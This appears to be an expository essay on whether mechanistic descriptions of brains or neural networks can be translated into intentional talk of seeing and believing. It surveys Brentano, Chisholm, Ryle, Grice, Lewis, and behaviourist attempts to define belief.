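# Whether mechanistic descriptions can be translated into talk of perceiving and believing

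## What are the two vocabularies, and what would count as translating one into the other?

There are two familiar ways to describe someone perceiving something. Suppose a woman at a bus stop sees a bus coming and believes it is the number 12. A physiologist describing the same few seconds would report that light from the bus reached her retina, signals travelled along the optic nerve, and cells in her visual cortex fired. Both descriptions may well be true, but the everyday one uses words like "sees" and "believes" where the physiologist's uses words like "retina" and "cortex". Since at least the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued over whether we could restate claims of one kind in the terms of the other, derive one kind from the other, or at least match them up. Vision scientists need a working answer whenever they record from nerve cells and draw a conclusion about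 what an animal sees. Engineers face the same question with artificial neural networks, since they can list every activation in a network and still disagree about whether it recognises buses.

The everyday description uses *intentional vocabulary*, words such as "sees", "believes" and "wants", which we use to say what a state is about or directed at. The physiologist's report and an account of a network's activations both use *mechanistic vocabulary*, words for parts, their activities and their causal organisation. "Intentional" here has no special connection with intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and describes the picture behind it, of the mind as a bow that can be aimed at different targets.

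### The marks of intentional vocabulary

The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano set the terms of the modern discussion in 1874. He wrote that "every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". For example, when people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they love, they love something. He called this feature "intentional inexistence" and held that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. Readers still dispute whether he meant that the object exists in the mind or that it need not exist at all. The bus case illustrates the feature on either reading.

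The woman's belief is about the bus, which is still two hundred metres away. The firing in her cortex also has causes down the street, but a list of them would include the headlamps, the wet road and the street lighting, and nothing in the list identifies the bus as what the firing is about. If she has misread a 21 as a 12, her belief is also false, but there is nothing false about the cells' response to the light that reached them.

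The object of a thought may also not exist. If the company has cancelled the number 12 bus, she may still wait for it, hope for it and believe that it is just round the corner, but it cannot splash her. Splashing is a relation that requires both parties to exist. In later remarks of 1911, Brentano observed that thinking of something requires only the thinker to exist, so it might be better to call it "quasi-relational".

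The remaining mark concerns the words used to report the belief. Suppose the number 12 is also tonight's last bus, and the woman does not know it. She believes that the number 12 is coming but not that the last bus is coming, so she may let it go and wait for the next one. Replacing "the number 12" with "the last bus" can therefore turn a true report of her belief into a false one. The same replacement cannot change the truth of a report that the number 12 splashed her, because the two descriptions pick out the same bus, whatever she knows. Logicians call sentences whose truth can change under such substitutions *intensional*, with an s.

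In 1957 Roderick Chisholm turned these features into three tests for sentences, and he went on to argue that no description of behaviour could replace such reports. A sentence reports something intentional if it passes any one of the tests. The first is that neither the sentence nor its negation implies that the thing named exists or that it doesn't. The second is that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make the sentence false. The third is that the sentence contains a "that" clause, and neither the sentence nor its negation implies that the clause is true. "She believes that the number 12 is coming" passes all three.

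"She sees the bus", by contrast, can be true only if there is a bus. If she is looking at a life-size advertisement, the most one can say is that she seemed to see a bus. Philosophers call "see" a *success verb*, like "win", a comparison that Gilbert Ryle made famous. The sentence also stays true if we replace "the bus" with another term for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the novelist Romain Gary, who also wrote as Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, even if they had no idea that the two were one man. In the same way, if the woman sees the number 12 and it is the last bus, she sees the last bus. But to see *that* it is the last bus, she has to recognise it as the last bus.

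If the light from the advertisement exactly matched the light from a bus, the woman's retina and cortex would do the same things in either case, even though she would see a bus in one and only seem to see one in the other. So no description confined to her head could be equivalent to "she sees the bus". Mechanistic vocabulary might still capture seeing, because a physiologist can also mention the large metal object down the road and the path of the light, but the mechanism described would then have to include part of the street.

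Chisholm's tests do not seem to define the intentional. Plain seeing is a problem for such a definition unless one denies that plain seeing is intentional, as some philosophers have considered doing. Sentences with no mental subject matter can also be intensional. All creatures with a kidney have a heart. Suppose it is a law of nature that animals with hearts have a pulse. It does not follow that it is a law that animals with kidneys have one, even if they are the very same animals. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) concludes that intensionality supplies no purely logical criterion, and that directedness itself has to serve as the mark of the intentional. This seems right, though the tests are good symptoms of intentional vocabulary and work best on "believes".

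### Content and vehicle

The *content* of a state is what it represents, and so determines what would make the state correct or mistaken. Its *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries that content. The content of the woman's belief is that the number 12 is coming, and the belief's vehicle, if it has one, is some condition of her brain. An electronic sign at the stop may carry the same content in lit diodes. A vehicle and its content need not share properties. The diodes can be amber, though the claim that the number 12 is coming has no colour, and nerve cells need not be red to carry the content that a red bus is near.

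The word "belief" makes it easy to lose hold of this distinction, since people use it both for a person's state and for the content of that state. "Her belief lasted ten seconds" is about the state. When one says that the driver shares her belief, one means the content, for the driver has no part in her brain. Mechanistic vocabulary suits vehicles very well: it gives their location, their timing and their effects. Content is where the difficulty lies. A belief looks like something local to the believer, and yet what makes it the belief it is involves a bus somewhere else, or a timetable, or a service that no longer runs. (The clause "if it has one" above was deliberate. Some philosophers doubt that each belief has a vehicle to itself.)

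### Six things that "translation" might mean

Translating mechanistic talk into talk of seeing and believing can mean anything from giving a dictionary definition to finding a rough correlation. In the strict sense, it means restating a claim from one vocabulary in the other without loss of meaning. The weaker connections need separate names, because an argument against one of them may not count against another.

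The first possible standard for translation is *sameness of meaning*. "Vixen" and "female fox" mean the same thing, and anyone who understands both expressions can tell this without examining a fox. If "she believes that the number 12 is coming" meant the same as "her brain is in state P", where P is some pattern of activity in the woman's brain, a competent speaker could recognise the equivalence just by understanding the words. A translation of this kind looks hopeless, because people talked perfectly well about one another's beliefs before anyone had heard of the visual cortex. Philosophers who wanted real definitions of belief mostly looked for them in behaviour rather than in nerve cells.

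*Necessary coextension* is a weaker requirement. Two expressions meet it if they apply to exactly the same things in every possible situation, whatever they mean. In Euclidean geometry, for example, "equilateral triangle" is about sides and "equiangular triangle" is about angles, but any possible triangle that fits one description fits the other. In the bus case, the claim would be that no possible creature could believe that the number 12 was coming without being in state P, or be in state P without believing it. A single coherent counterexample would refute this, such as a visitor with a quite different nervous system who reads the number on the bus and puts out an arm to stop it.

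A *bridge law* is a lawlike generalisation that links a term of one vocabulary to a term of the other, and it has to hold only given the actual laws of nature. For example, it might be a law that a human being seems to see a bus when, and only when, her visual system is in state P. Such a law would also cover cases that never arise, such as what she would have seemed to see had her visual system been in state P an hour ago. On the account of reduction associated with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, a scientist reduces one theory to another by deducing the first from the second. Nothing of interest about belief follows from premises that never mention belief, so the deduction needs a bridge law to link the two vocabularies. The standard example outside psychology links the temperature of a gas to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Donald Davidson denied that strict laws of this kind connect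 the mental with the physical.

One can give up bridge laws and keep an *identity of particular events*. At four minutes past eleven, the woman comes to believe that the number 12 is on its way, and on this view her coming to believe it is the same event as a certain event in her brain. Similarly, signing a lease on a given afternoon may be nothing other than a certain movement of a pen, though no law connects movements of that shape with leases, and the next tenant may sign by clicking on a box. The identity therefore gives no rule for inferring tomorrow's belief from tomorrow's brain state. The scale is not strictly ordered at this step, because a dualist, who takes mental and physical events to be distinct, could accept bridge laws and reject the identity.

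The next candidate is an *empirical mapping that holds under stated conditions*. A research team might show the woman several hundred photographs of buses and lorries, record activity in her cortex, and fit a statistical model that identifies from the recordings which kind of vehicle she was looking at nine times out of ten. The result is established only for this woman, looking at these photographs in good light with her attention on the screen. The team would have to test whether the model works for her neighbour, or for a real bus in fog. Such a mapping doesn't commit anyone to a view of what seeing is, but it provides a practical way of getting from one description to the other, which bare identity does not.

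The weakest relation is *mere compatibility*, which requires only that both descriptions could be true together. "She believes that the number 12 is coming" is compatible with every truth about her neurons, but it is also compatible with the fact that copper conducts electricity, so compatibility alone does not connect the two descriptions.

### Untranslatable, irreducible, incommensurable, incompatible

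The denials are at least as easy to confuse. Philosophers who call the two vocabularies *untranslatable* deny that statements in one mean the same as statements in the other. Those who call one vocabulary *irreducible* to the other usually make the stronger claim that nobody could derive its claims from the other's, even with bridge laws, although some use the word only to mean that its terms can't be defined in the other's. The difference matters because physicists treat the behaviour of gases as a successful reduction even though "temperature", as a cook uses it, does not mean "mean kinetic energy". Two descriptions are *incompatible* if they cannot both be true.

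Two descriptions of the bus can both be true even if neither can be translated into the other. The company's accountant writes that the bus has lost two thirds of its book value, and the mechanic writes that its brake pads are worn and its radiator leaks. Both are correct, but no sentence about pads and radiators means what the accountant's sentence means. It is also hard to see how anyone could derive book value from the state of the machinery, since book value depends on a purchase price and a set of accounting rules. Nor do two descriptions have to be untranslatable to be incompatible. "The bus is full" and "the bus is not full" are in the same vocabulary, and at most one of them is true.

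*Incommensurable* has a longer history and a less settled use. The word comes from Greek geometry, where it describes the side and diagonal of a square, because no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both. We can still compare the two lengths as closely as we like (the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times the side). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler applied the word to a question very close to this one in 1920. He wrote that psychology must look for connections between its own phenomena and those of the other sciences, and that if the search fails, it must recognise that its categories and theirs are incommensurable.

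Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made the term "incommensurable" famous in 1962 by applying it to successive scientific theories. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, explained that both had claimed that words such as "force" and "mass" often change their meaning with the theory, and that when they do, the terms of one theory cannot all be defined in the vocabulary of the other. The claim was narrower than many readers took it to be. Yates, in *Are there Alternative Conceptual Frameworks?*, quotes Kuhn's later formulation, that two theories are incommensurable if there is no language into which both can be translated "without residue or loss", and stresses that this never meant the theories could not be compared. In remarks published after his death, Kuhn (2014) added that he had only ever meant the claim to apply to particular sets of interrelated terms, not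 to whole languages.

Richard Rorty's *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) defines commensurability in terms of settling disputes, whereas Kuhn's point was about meaning. In the definition, which Bernstein quotes in *The Specter Haunting Multiculturalism* (2010), statements are commensurable if they are "able to be brought under a set of rules" for reaching rational agreement on what would settle the issue wherever they seem to conflict. Suppose the woman insists that she saw the bus, and the physiologist insists that she cannot have done, because a recording shows that her visual cortex barely responded. If they agree on what would decide between them, their claims are commensurable in Rorty's sense, even if neither can translate the other's words. Bernstein recommends always saying in what respect two vocabularies are incommensurable, and that advice is worth following here.

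Feyerabend's version of incommensurability leads back to incompatibility. On his view, the terms of incommensurable theories differ so much in meaning that no prediction of one can formally contradict a prediction of the other. The theories still cannot both be true, because the principles of the new one imply that the old one's terms refer to nothing real. An Aristotelian who says that the ball fell means that its impetus pushed it towards its natural place; if Newton is right, there is no such impetus. Feyerabend also ruled out using both sets of concepts in a single argument, but vision scientists do this all the time when they reason from what cells did to what someone saw. Calling the two vocabularies incommensurable in his sense is therefore a very strong claim. It treats "she believes that the number 12 is coming" as part of a theory that competes with neuroscience to explain the same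 facts, as impetus competed with gravity. Eliminative materialists, who deny that there are any beliefs, accept something close to that, but they need to argue for it separately, because a failure of translation does not establish it.

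## Is seeing something that a physiologist could find?

A physiologist can trace the effects of light from the bus as far as the visual cortex of the woman at the stop. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought that misunderstanding the verb "see" leads people to expect that further tracing would reach her seeing of the bus, either as the final event in the series or as something that event produces. He argued this in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and pressed it harder in a set of lectures, *Dilemmas* (1954).

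### Ryle's argument from success verbs

Ryle's task verbs, such as "look", "hunt", "travel" and "treat", describe what a person is busy doing. His achievement or success verbs, such as "see", "find", "arrive" and "cure", report that something succeeded. Ryle thought seeing is related to looking as catching is to angling. An angler who catches a trout has not performed a further activity alongside his fishing. Because both kinds of verb are grammatically active, it is easy to suppose that looking and seeing are two activities that a person might do at once, like walking and humming.

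Two differences persuaded him. First, when we use a success verb, we assert that something is the case beyond what the person was doing. A runner wins only if she runs and her rivals reach the tape after her, and the woman sees a bus only if there is one. A proofreader who says that she saw a misprint will take it back if the dictionary supports the printer, however hard she looked and whatever went on in her while she was looking. Second, some adverbs that describe looking or aiming don't apply to seeing or hitting. One can scan a hedgerow slowly or systematically and aim at a target in vain, but one can't see a nest in either of those ways or hit the target in vain.

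Ryle concluded that a success, apart from cases of pure luck, is the fact that a performance had a certain result, and not a further performance. He said that verbs such as "see" belong to "the vocabulary of the referee", since a referee who awards a goal reports the result of a kick rather than another movement of the striker's leg. He thought this also removed an old puzzle. Philosophers had noticed that a person who spots a hawk finds the hawk but never finds her seeing of it, and some inferred that seeing must be a peculiarly transparent process. If "see" does not stand for a process, there was no process for them to find.

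In *Dilemmas*, Ryle observed that neurophysiologists who study perception rely on what they and their assistants can see through their instruments and hear from, say, a Geiger counter, so their theory should not imply that people are only ever aware of the last effects inside their own heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle on Perception*, Ryle accepted the causal story as far as the nerve impulses but objected to the final step from impulses to private sense-impressions. In his view, we believe in pains and tickles because we have them, but in sense-impressions only because the theory seems to need one more link.

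Set out in steps, the argument of *Dilemmas* is this:

1. "See", like "win" and "reach", is a success verb.
2. Verbs of this kind do not stand for processes that go on in someone, or for states that someone remains in.
3. So there is no process or state of seeing.
4. What a physiologist can locate, measure and correlate with other things is always a process or a state.
5. So no physiologist will locate the seeing, however good his instruments.

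Ryle thought it hopeless for a physiologist to look for seeing, and he blamed the search on something close to "inattention to grammar". He thought we can answer "What made him flinch?" but not "What made him see?"

Ryle did think there were other questions to ask about seeing, which he called questions of technique. To see a misprint, a reader has to know how to spell, and some ways of going through a page catch more errors than others. In his 1956 paper "Sensation", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that these and causal questions "are questions of quite different types", and that no number of answers to causal questions would answer questions of technique. A complete account of the light reflected from the word "recieve", and of the impulses it set off, would not include the fact that two letters are in the wrong order, since only a convention of English spelling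 makes the order wrong. Pfisterer (2014), in *Ryle on Perception*, complains that most commentators have concentrated on Ryle's negative claims and neglected his constructive suggestions. The complaint seems fair, because the point about technique does not depend on any theory of verbs.

### Hamlyn and Hanson

D. W. Hamlyn's *The Psychology of Perception* (1957) applied this line of thought to experimental psychology. His main target was the Gestalt school, which explained how things look by appealing to organising processes in the brain. Köhler, who wrote of incommensurable categories, was a leading member of the school. Hamlyn allowed that certain processes in the eye and brain may be necessary for seeing. But he denied that an account of them could amount to an account of perceiving, since the concept of perceiving has standards of correctness built into it.

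The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson made a related point about the retina in a passage of *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), which Feser (2025) reproduces in *Hanson on observation*. An astronomer who is drunk, drugged, hypnotised or distracted may fail to see the sun, although his retina registers it as usual. The retinal reaction is only a photochemical excitation. "People, not their eyes, see," Hanson wrote. This argument is convincing about retinas but much less so when he extends it to the nerves behind the eyes, since drink and hypnosis presumably act there, and a physiologist could reply that the drunk astronomer's cortex differs from the sober one's.

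Hanson held that seeing is an experience, whereas Ryle denied that "see" signifies an experience in the usual sense of something one undergoes. Their views are closer on the role of knowledge. To see a bacillus, other than in the way an infant might, a man has to know what a bacillus is, just as a proofreader has to know how to spell. Hanson insisted that this knowledge is not a second act that the man adds to a bare visual one.

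### What a point about verbs can rule out

The weak step in Ryle's argument is the move from "success" to "neither process nor state". *Perceptual Events, States, and Processes* (1962) objects that a success can be an event, and that "see" can also report a state or a process. Ryle had already conceded much of this. In *The Concept of Mind* he called success words "genuine episodic words", since a player scores at a particular moment, and he noted that some successes last. People keep secrets for years, and a birdwatcher who has spotted a hawk may keep it in view. If the woman at the stop keeps the bus in view for ten seconds, it is hard to deny that during that time she is in some condition that she was not in before.

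The 1962 paper holds that perceptual events have both a physical and an epistemological aspect, because an observer knows a perception in a different way from the person who has it. On this view, physiology alone cannot account for seeing, and reducing either aspect to the other would be a category mistake, a confusion about what type of thing one is dealing with. So one can reject Ryle's premise and still hold that neither description can be reduced to the other.

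Even if we admit that seeing is an event, it doesn't follow that it happens in the head. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister's baby is born, perhaps on another continent, and a doctor examining her at that moment would find nothing new. Winning a race is partly like this, because it depends on where the other runners are.

Science can still explain a good deal about winning. Suppose a runner wins the 1,500 metres. As Ryle says, there is no process of winning in her legs over and above the running, and looking for one would be a waste of time. But a physiologist can measure how much oxygen her muscles take up and how late they tire, and use these measurements to explain why she finished in four minutes and two seconds. If the physiologist adds that nobody else finished in under four minutes and five, he has explained why she won. Ryle could hardly object, since in *Dilemmas* he imagines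 a scientifically trained athletics coach who finds out how fatigue, alcohol, tobacco and lumbago affect his runners' performances.

We can explain cases of seeing in the same way. If one proofreader sees a misprint that her colleague misses, the colleague may need new spectacles, or he may be unable to spell. An eye doctor could establish the first and a schoolteacher the second, and either finding would explain both her success and his failure. In the chapter *Perception*, Ryle is content to leave the causes of defective sight to doctors. But it is difficult to limit physiology to explaining failures, because a doctor who knows why a clouded lens stops a man from seeing also knows something about how people with clear lenses see.

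The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the possibility of a psychological theory of perception in "Could There Be a Theory of Perception?" (1966). The natural reply to Ryle along these lines is that even if "see" names an achievement rather than a process, psychologists can ask which processes bring it about. In 1975 Fodor remarked that it was hard to think of an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Ryle. Ryle's own list of verbs that had misled people into postulating inner operations includes "deduce" and "recall" as well as "see". An argument that would halt research on reasoning and memory as well as vision probably proves too much.

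Fodor thought that philosophers influenced by Ryle and Wittgenstein resisted inner mental causes because they assumed such causes would be non-physical, and so felt driven to behaviourism, on which talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. But mental causes might be physical, so "the choice between dualism and behaviorism is not exhaustive", as he wrote in 1968 in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. Bertrand Russell, in *My Philosophical Development*, called the problem of perception "scientific not philosophical", or at any rate no longer philosophical. That goes too far in the other direction, because a physiologist has to know what counts as seeing before he can look for what it depends on.

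Ryle's argument succeeds against the picture of seeing as one more item at the end of the causal chain, but it doesn't apply to the statement that it *looks* to the woman as if a bus is coming. That statement can be true when there is no bus, so "looks" is not a success verb. Ryle's case against a state of this kind therefore has to rest on his separate doubts about sense-impressions.

### Is causation part of the concept?

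Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, began with statements about how things look. Suppose it looks to a man as if there is a clock on the shelf. For him to see a clock there, one must also be on the shelf, in front of his eyes, but Grice argued that this is not enough. An expert might be stimulating the man's cortex so that it would look to him as if there were a clock even if the shelf were empty. If his impression stayed the same when someone took the clock away, we would be inclined to say that he had not been seeing it.

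A less fanciful case involves two similar pillars. One stands in front of a man, hidden behind a mirror that reflects the other. He sees the reflected pillar and not the hidden one, even though there is a pillar in front of him, just as there looks to be. Grice suggested that in both cases the object isn't seen because it plays no part in producing the impression. Part of seeing something is that it causes things to look as they do.

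On this analysis, Ryle was right that seeing is not the last link in the chain. The last link is that it looks to the woman as if a bus is coming, and to say "she sees the bus" is to report that link, the bus and the connection between them. Grice also answered the complaint that nobody ordinarily talks about the causes of normal perception. If a man in the street sees an elephant approaching and thinks his eyes are deceiving him, one could quite naturally tell him that it looks that way because an elephant *is* approaching. The same remark to one's neighbour at the circus would be odd but still true.

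Most educated people would agree that objects affect those who see them. Paul Snowdon asked what entitles anyone to call this part of the *concept* of seeing. In his 1981 paper, included in Noe and Thompson's anthology *Vision and Mind* (2002), he separates three claims: that an object must affect anyone who sees it, that the effect must be a state of its looking to the person as if something is so, and that both of these are conceptual truths. He suggested that one should be able to support a conceptual truth with facts that anyone who has the concept would readily acknowledge, whatever their education. Most educated people also know that the earth goes round the sun, but people did not learn that by reflecting on what "earth" means. The fact that a bus affects someone who sees it may be a discovery of the same sort.

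P. F. Strawson had argued that the causal idea is present from the start, since we take perception to be a reliable way of finding out about things, which involves assuming that we would not even have seemed to perceive a thing if it had not been there. Snowdon replied with the case of a man who sees a coin with an identical coin directly behind it. If the front coin were removed, the scene would look the same to him, yet he does see the front coin. Snowdon added that perception could be reliable without objects causing it, because some third thing could produce both the objects and our perceptions and keep them matched. McGinn, in *Causality and Perception*, also denies that the concept of seeing is causal. Snowdon's own alternative is a form of disjunctivism, which denies that seeing a clock and merely seeming to see one share a common inner state.

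If every competent speaker grasps the causal condition, their answers about particular cases should reflect it. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016), in *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception*, put versions of Grice's cases to people with no formal training in philosophy. They excluded 65 people who got a comprehension question wrong and analysed the answers of the other 68, nearly all students. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they would see the object. The average was 9.4 for an ordinary tomato and 2.1 for the pillar behind the mirror. In the clock case, where a scientist stimulates the brain, the average was 4.4, but opinions varied widely, with a quarter of the participants choosing 1 and 15 per cent choosing 10. When a drug made it look as if there was a snake where there really was one, 22 per cent chose 1 and 21 per cent chose 10.

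Roberts and colleagues conclude that ordinary judgement strongly supports at most the condition that nothing blocks the view. One problem with their materials is that neither the clock story nor the snake story says that the participant's eyes have stopped working, so someone could reasonably assume that the real snake was also contributing to how things looked. The results make it harder to claim that everyone who can use the word "see" agrees with Grice, but they do not establish that the causal link is a discovery.

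If Grice is right, anyone who says that the woman sees the bus is already saying something about causes, so the everyday description is connected to the physiologist's by its meaning. If Snowdon is right, the connection is empirical. The difference matters a lot for translation, but the physiologist can investigate the connection equally well in either case.

### Filling in the causal route

Seeing an object may require that the object cause the viewer's impression, but many other things cause it too. When a woman sees a bus in daylight, the causes include the sun and her own eyes, and she does not see her eyes. H. H. Price proposed a way to pick out the object seen. Changing the sun would alter everything she sees, but changing the bus would alter only part of it, so Price took the object seen to be the one whose condition makes that local difference. Grice replied with the example of several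 objects on a dark night, each lit by its own concealed torch. Interfering with one torch changes only one part of the scene, but the viewer does not see the torch.

Grice concluded that seeing an object depends on how the object contributes to the impression. He thought light waves and retinas were not part of the ordinary concept, because people who have never heard of either can say perfectly well what they see. The philosopher should instead use examples to indicate the kind of contribution required. An object must produce the impression in the kind of way in which my hand, when I look at it in a good light, makes it look to me as if there is a hand there, "whatever that kind of way may be". He saw nothing absurd in a non-specialist concept that contained "a blank space to be filled in by the specialist". If we were unsure whether a creature with peculiar sense-organs could see, we might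 well want an expert to compare its organs with the human eye.

The blank has to exclude *deviant causal chains*, in which the right cause produces the right effect in the wrong way. Lewis (1980) gives several examples in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*. In one, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that, when on, give him the visual experience of a certain sort of landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on whenever the average brightness in front of him passes a threshold. One day he happens to be facing that sort of landscape when it is bright enough to turn the electrodes on. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he does not see the scene. He would have had the same experience if he had been facing an equally bright car park.

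One could rule out the light meter by requiring the standard process that normally links objects to human viewers. Lewis noticed a dilemma about what "standard" means. If it means the process involving light, lens and retina, few people know enough to have the concept of seeing. If it means the most common process, hallucination could count as seeing if it became common enough. He thought we could avoid both problems by using "the standard process" to pick out the process that actually occurs, then referring to that same process when considering other possibilities. In much the same way, chemists can tell us that water is H2O, though "water" has never meant "H2O".

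His more serious objection was that the requirement excludes too much. Imagine a prosthetic eye made of a miniature television camera, a computer and an array of electrodes in the brain, which gives a blind person experiences that match whatever is in front of her. The standard process is absent, and yet Lewis had no doubt that she would see. He proposed that what matters is how her experience would have varied with the scene. Take a large class of possible scenes and divide it into many groups that do not overlap. Lewis requires that:

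- any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it; and
- any two scenes from different groups would cause different experiences.

The prosthetic eye meets both conditions and the light meter meets neither. The second condition is there because seeing is a capacity to tell scenes apart, and in pitch darkness one's experience matches any dark scene equally well. The size of the class, the number of groups in it and the closeness of the match are all matters of degree, so there will be borderline cases of seeing. Lewis claimed only that such conditions are sufficient for seeing, and left open whether there are other ways to see. *On the Capacity for Vision Through Sensory Substitution* (Pence 2018) discusses real devices that convert visual input into touch or sound. Experienced users can distinguish objects and will jerk back from a looming surface. Their experience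 clearly depends on the scene, but it remains doubtful whether it is *visual*.

The proposal did not eliminate the role of mechanism as completely as Lewis first thought. Another of his examples of not seeing was a man looking at a wizard whose spell makes him hallucinate at random. By luck, the hallucination matches what is in front of him. In a postscript, which Noe and Thompson print, Lewis admits that his conditions classify this man as seeing, because a wide range of scenes without the wizard would have given him matching experiences in the normal way. Cliff Landesman had pointed this out to him in 1984. Lewis then allowed secondary considerations to count, including an abnormal mechanism and a low chance of a match, though he thought they could overturn a clear case only when they were all strong and all favored the same verdict.

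Lewis also imagined a censor who does nothing while the scene is as it is, but who would give his victim the same experience if the scene were different. Lewis held that the victim does not see, because he cannot discriminate between scenes. *Censored Vision*, a 1982 reply published under the name Bruce LeCatt, holds that he does see, because each stage of the process still depends on the one before it. The case is hard because the man's eyes and brain do everything that a sighted person's do, and a physiologist who examined only them would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

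Lewis analyses "sees" as a pattern of causes and effects, without mentioning retinas or nerve cells. A physiologist might be able to test parts of this pattern by changing the scene, but the pattern also includes a visual experience that *matches* the scene. Lewis says an experience matches when its content is correct, and he takes its content to be, roughly, the content of the belief it tends to produce. Anyone who wants to put the whole analysis in mechanistic terms will therefore have to say what believing is.

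## Can belief be defined without using words like "believes"?

Lewis's analysis of seeing leaves belief unexplained. In the 1930s, *logical behaviourists* such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel thought they could say what belief is without intentional vocabulary. They held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as some statement about her behaviour. Ryle later defended a milder version, on which most statements about minds are about what people are disposed to do.

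### Belief as a disposition to act

On the behaviourist's proposal, belief is a disposition, like solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never goes near water, because it would dissolve if it did. Similarly, a woman who is asleep can believe that the number 12 bus stops outside the library, because that is where she would go to catch it. The proposal would also explain how her neighbours can know what she believes without looking inside her head.

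Suppose we want to define the belief that it is raining. A first attempt might be:

- She believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she left the house.

This is wrong about anyone who enjoys walking in the rain. Such a woman may know perfectly well that it is pouring and leave her umbrella in the stand. The natural repair is to mention what she wants:

- She believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she left the house and wanted to stay dry.

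But "wants" is as much a part of intentional vocabulary as "believes", so the behaviourist has to define it as well. If wanting to stay dry is also a disposition, the obvious candidate is a disposition to take an umbrella on leaving the house when one believes that it is raining. Substituting this for "wanted to stay dry" gives:

- She believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she left the house and were disposed to take one when she believed that it was raining.

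The definition now uses "believes" to explain "believes." It is also inaccurate, because a woman who wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining will still leave the umbrella behind if she thinks it leaks or mistakes it for a walking stick. Each exception requires another clause about what she believes.

Belief is hard to define in terms of behaviour because behaviour depends on beliefs and desires jointly. A woman who goes out without an umbrella may think it is dry and want to stay dry, or she may think it is raining and want to get wet. Watching her for longer will help us decide, but her later actions will also depend on both her beliefs and her desires. Even saying "It's raining" shows what she believes only if she wants to tell the truth and knows what the words mean.

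One could instead try to define wanting by something measurable, as psychologists do when they measure a rat's hunger by the hours since its last meal. That may work for rats and food, but there is no comparable measure of wanting to stay dry or wanting to catch the last bus.

### Chisholm's search for a way out

Chisholm criticised several definitions of belief in "Sentences about Believing" (1955–56), and his later *Perceiving* gives the fullest statement of the difficulty. It recasts Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. We can describe everything that is not psychological without intentional sentences, but to describe believing or perceiving we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we would not need for anything else. A cash register may be said to know that 7 and 5 are 12, but we can just as well say that pressing two keys makes it print a slip marked "12". But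 if we report that a man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", we avoid an intentional sentence only by inventing a term for taking something to be a deer.

Chisholm then looked for the most likely ways to refute the thesis. One was to define belief through language, so that a man believes there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. But "refers to unicorns" is itself intentional, since a word can refer to unicorns whether or not there are any. Carnap had proposed a behavioural account, on which a predicate's meaning for a speaker is the general condition an object must fulfil for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate to it. But suppose Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes to "Hund?" (German for "dog"). By Carnap's definition, the fox then meets the condition for being a "Hund".

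Requiring Karl to be right more often than not is not enough. If he meets only one fox in his life and misidentifies it, the fox fails the condition for his word "Fuchs". If he thinks he sees a unicorn only once, and it is really a horse, the horse satisfies the condition for his word "Einhorn". Both problems can be avoided by saying that Karl applies "Hund" to whatever he *believes* to be a dog, but then the meaning of "Hund" can't be used to define belief. Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

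Hans Reichenbach tried to define belief in terms of bodily states. In his first version, a man takes something to be a dog if he is in some bodily state that he is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. Being alive is such a state, so every living man would always be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach then required the man to have all the neural properties that such stimulation makes physically necessary. But under that definition, a man could never look at a dog without taking it for one.

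Chisholm thought the most promising way to define belief without such words was through expectation. Perhaps to expect something is to be in a bodily state that its occurrence would fulfil or its absence would disrupt, where "fulfil" and "disrupt" are terms for reinforcement and shock. Jones, for example, expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, he will show no signs of fulfilment. If he takes a stranger for his aunt, he will show all of them. If he thinks he is at the bus terminal, he may be startled to find her there. To exclude these cases, we have to mention whom Jones takes the woman to be and where he believes he is, but taking and believing are the notions we hoped to define.

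Chisholm did not present this series of failed attempts as a proof. He allowed that some simple expectancies in animals and infants might be definable in terms of reinforcement, and that someone might yet analyse belief into such expectancies. Still, the attempts fail for a common reason. What people do depends on how they take things to be, so any definition that mentions only how things are will go wrong when people are mistaken. It is hard to see how adding more behaviour of the same kind to the definition could help.

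### Chisholm and Sellars

In letters published in 1958, Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars argued about whether thought or language comes first in explaining how anything can be about anything. However, Tsuchiya observes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both rejected a behaviouristic reduction of words like "think" and "believe".

Chisholm held that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, but that marks and noises are about things only because people use them to express thoughts. Sellars thought that we understand thinking on the model of speaking. He imagined ancestors who could discuss public objects and what one another's words meant, but had no words for thoughts. One of them, whom Sellars called Jones, noticed that people act intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he supposed that speech-like episodes occur inside them, and his neighbours learned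 to describe themselves in the same way.

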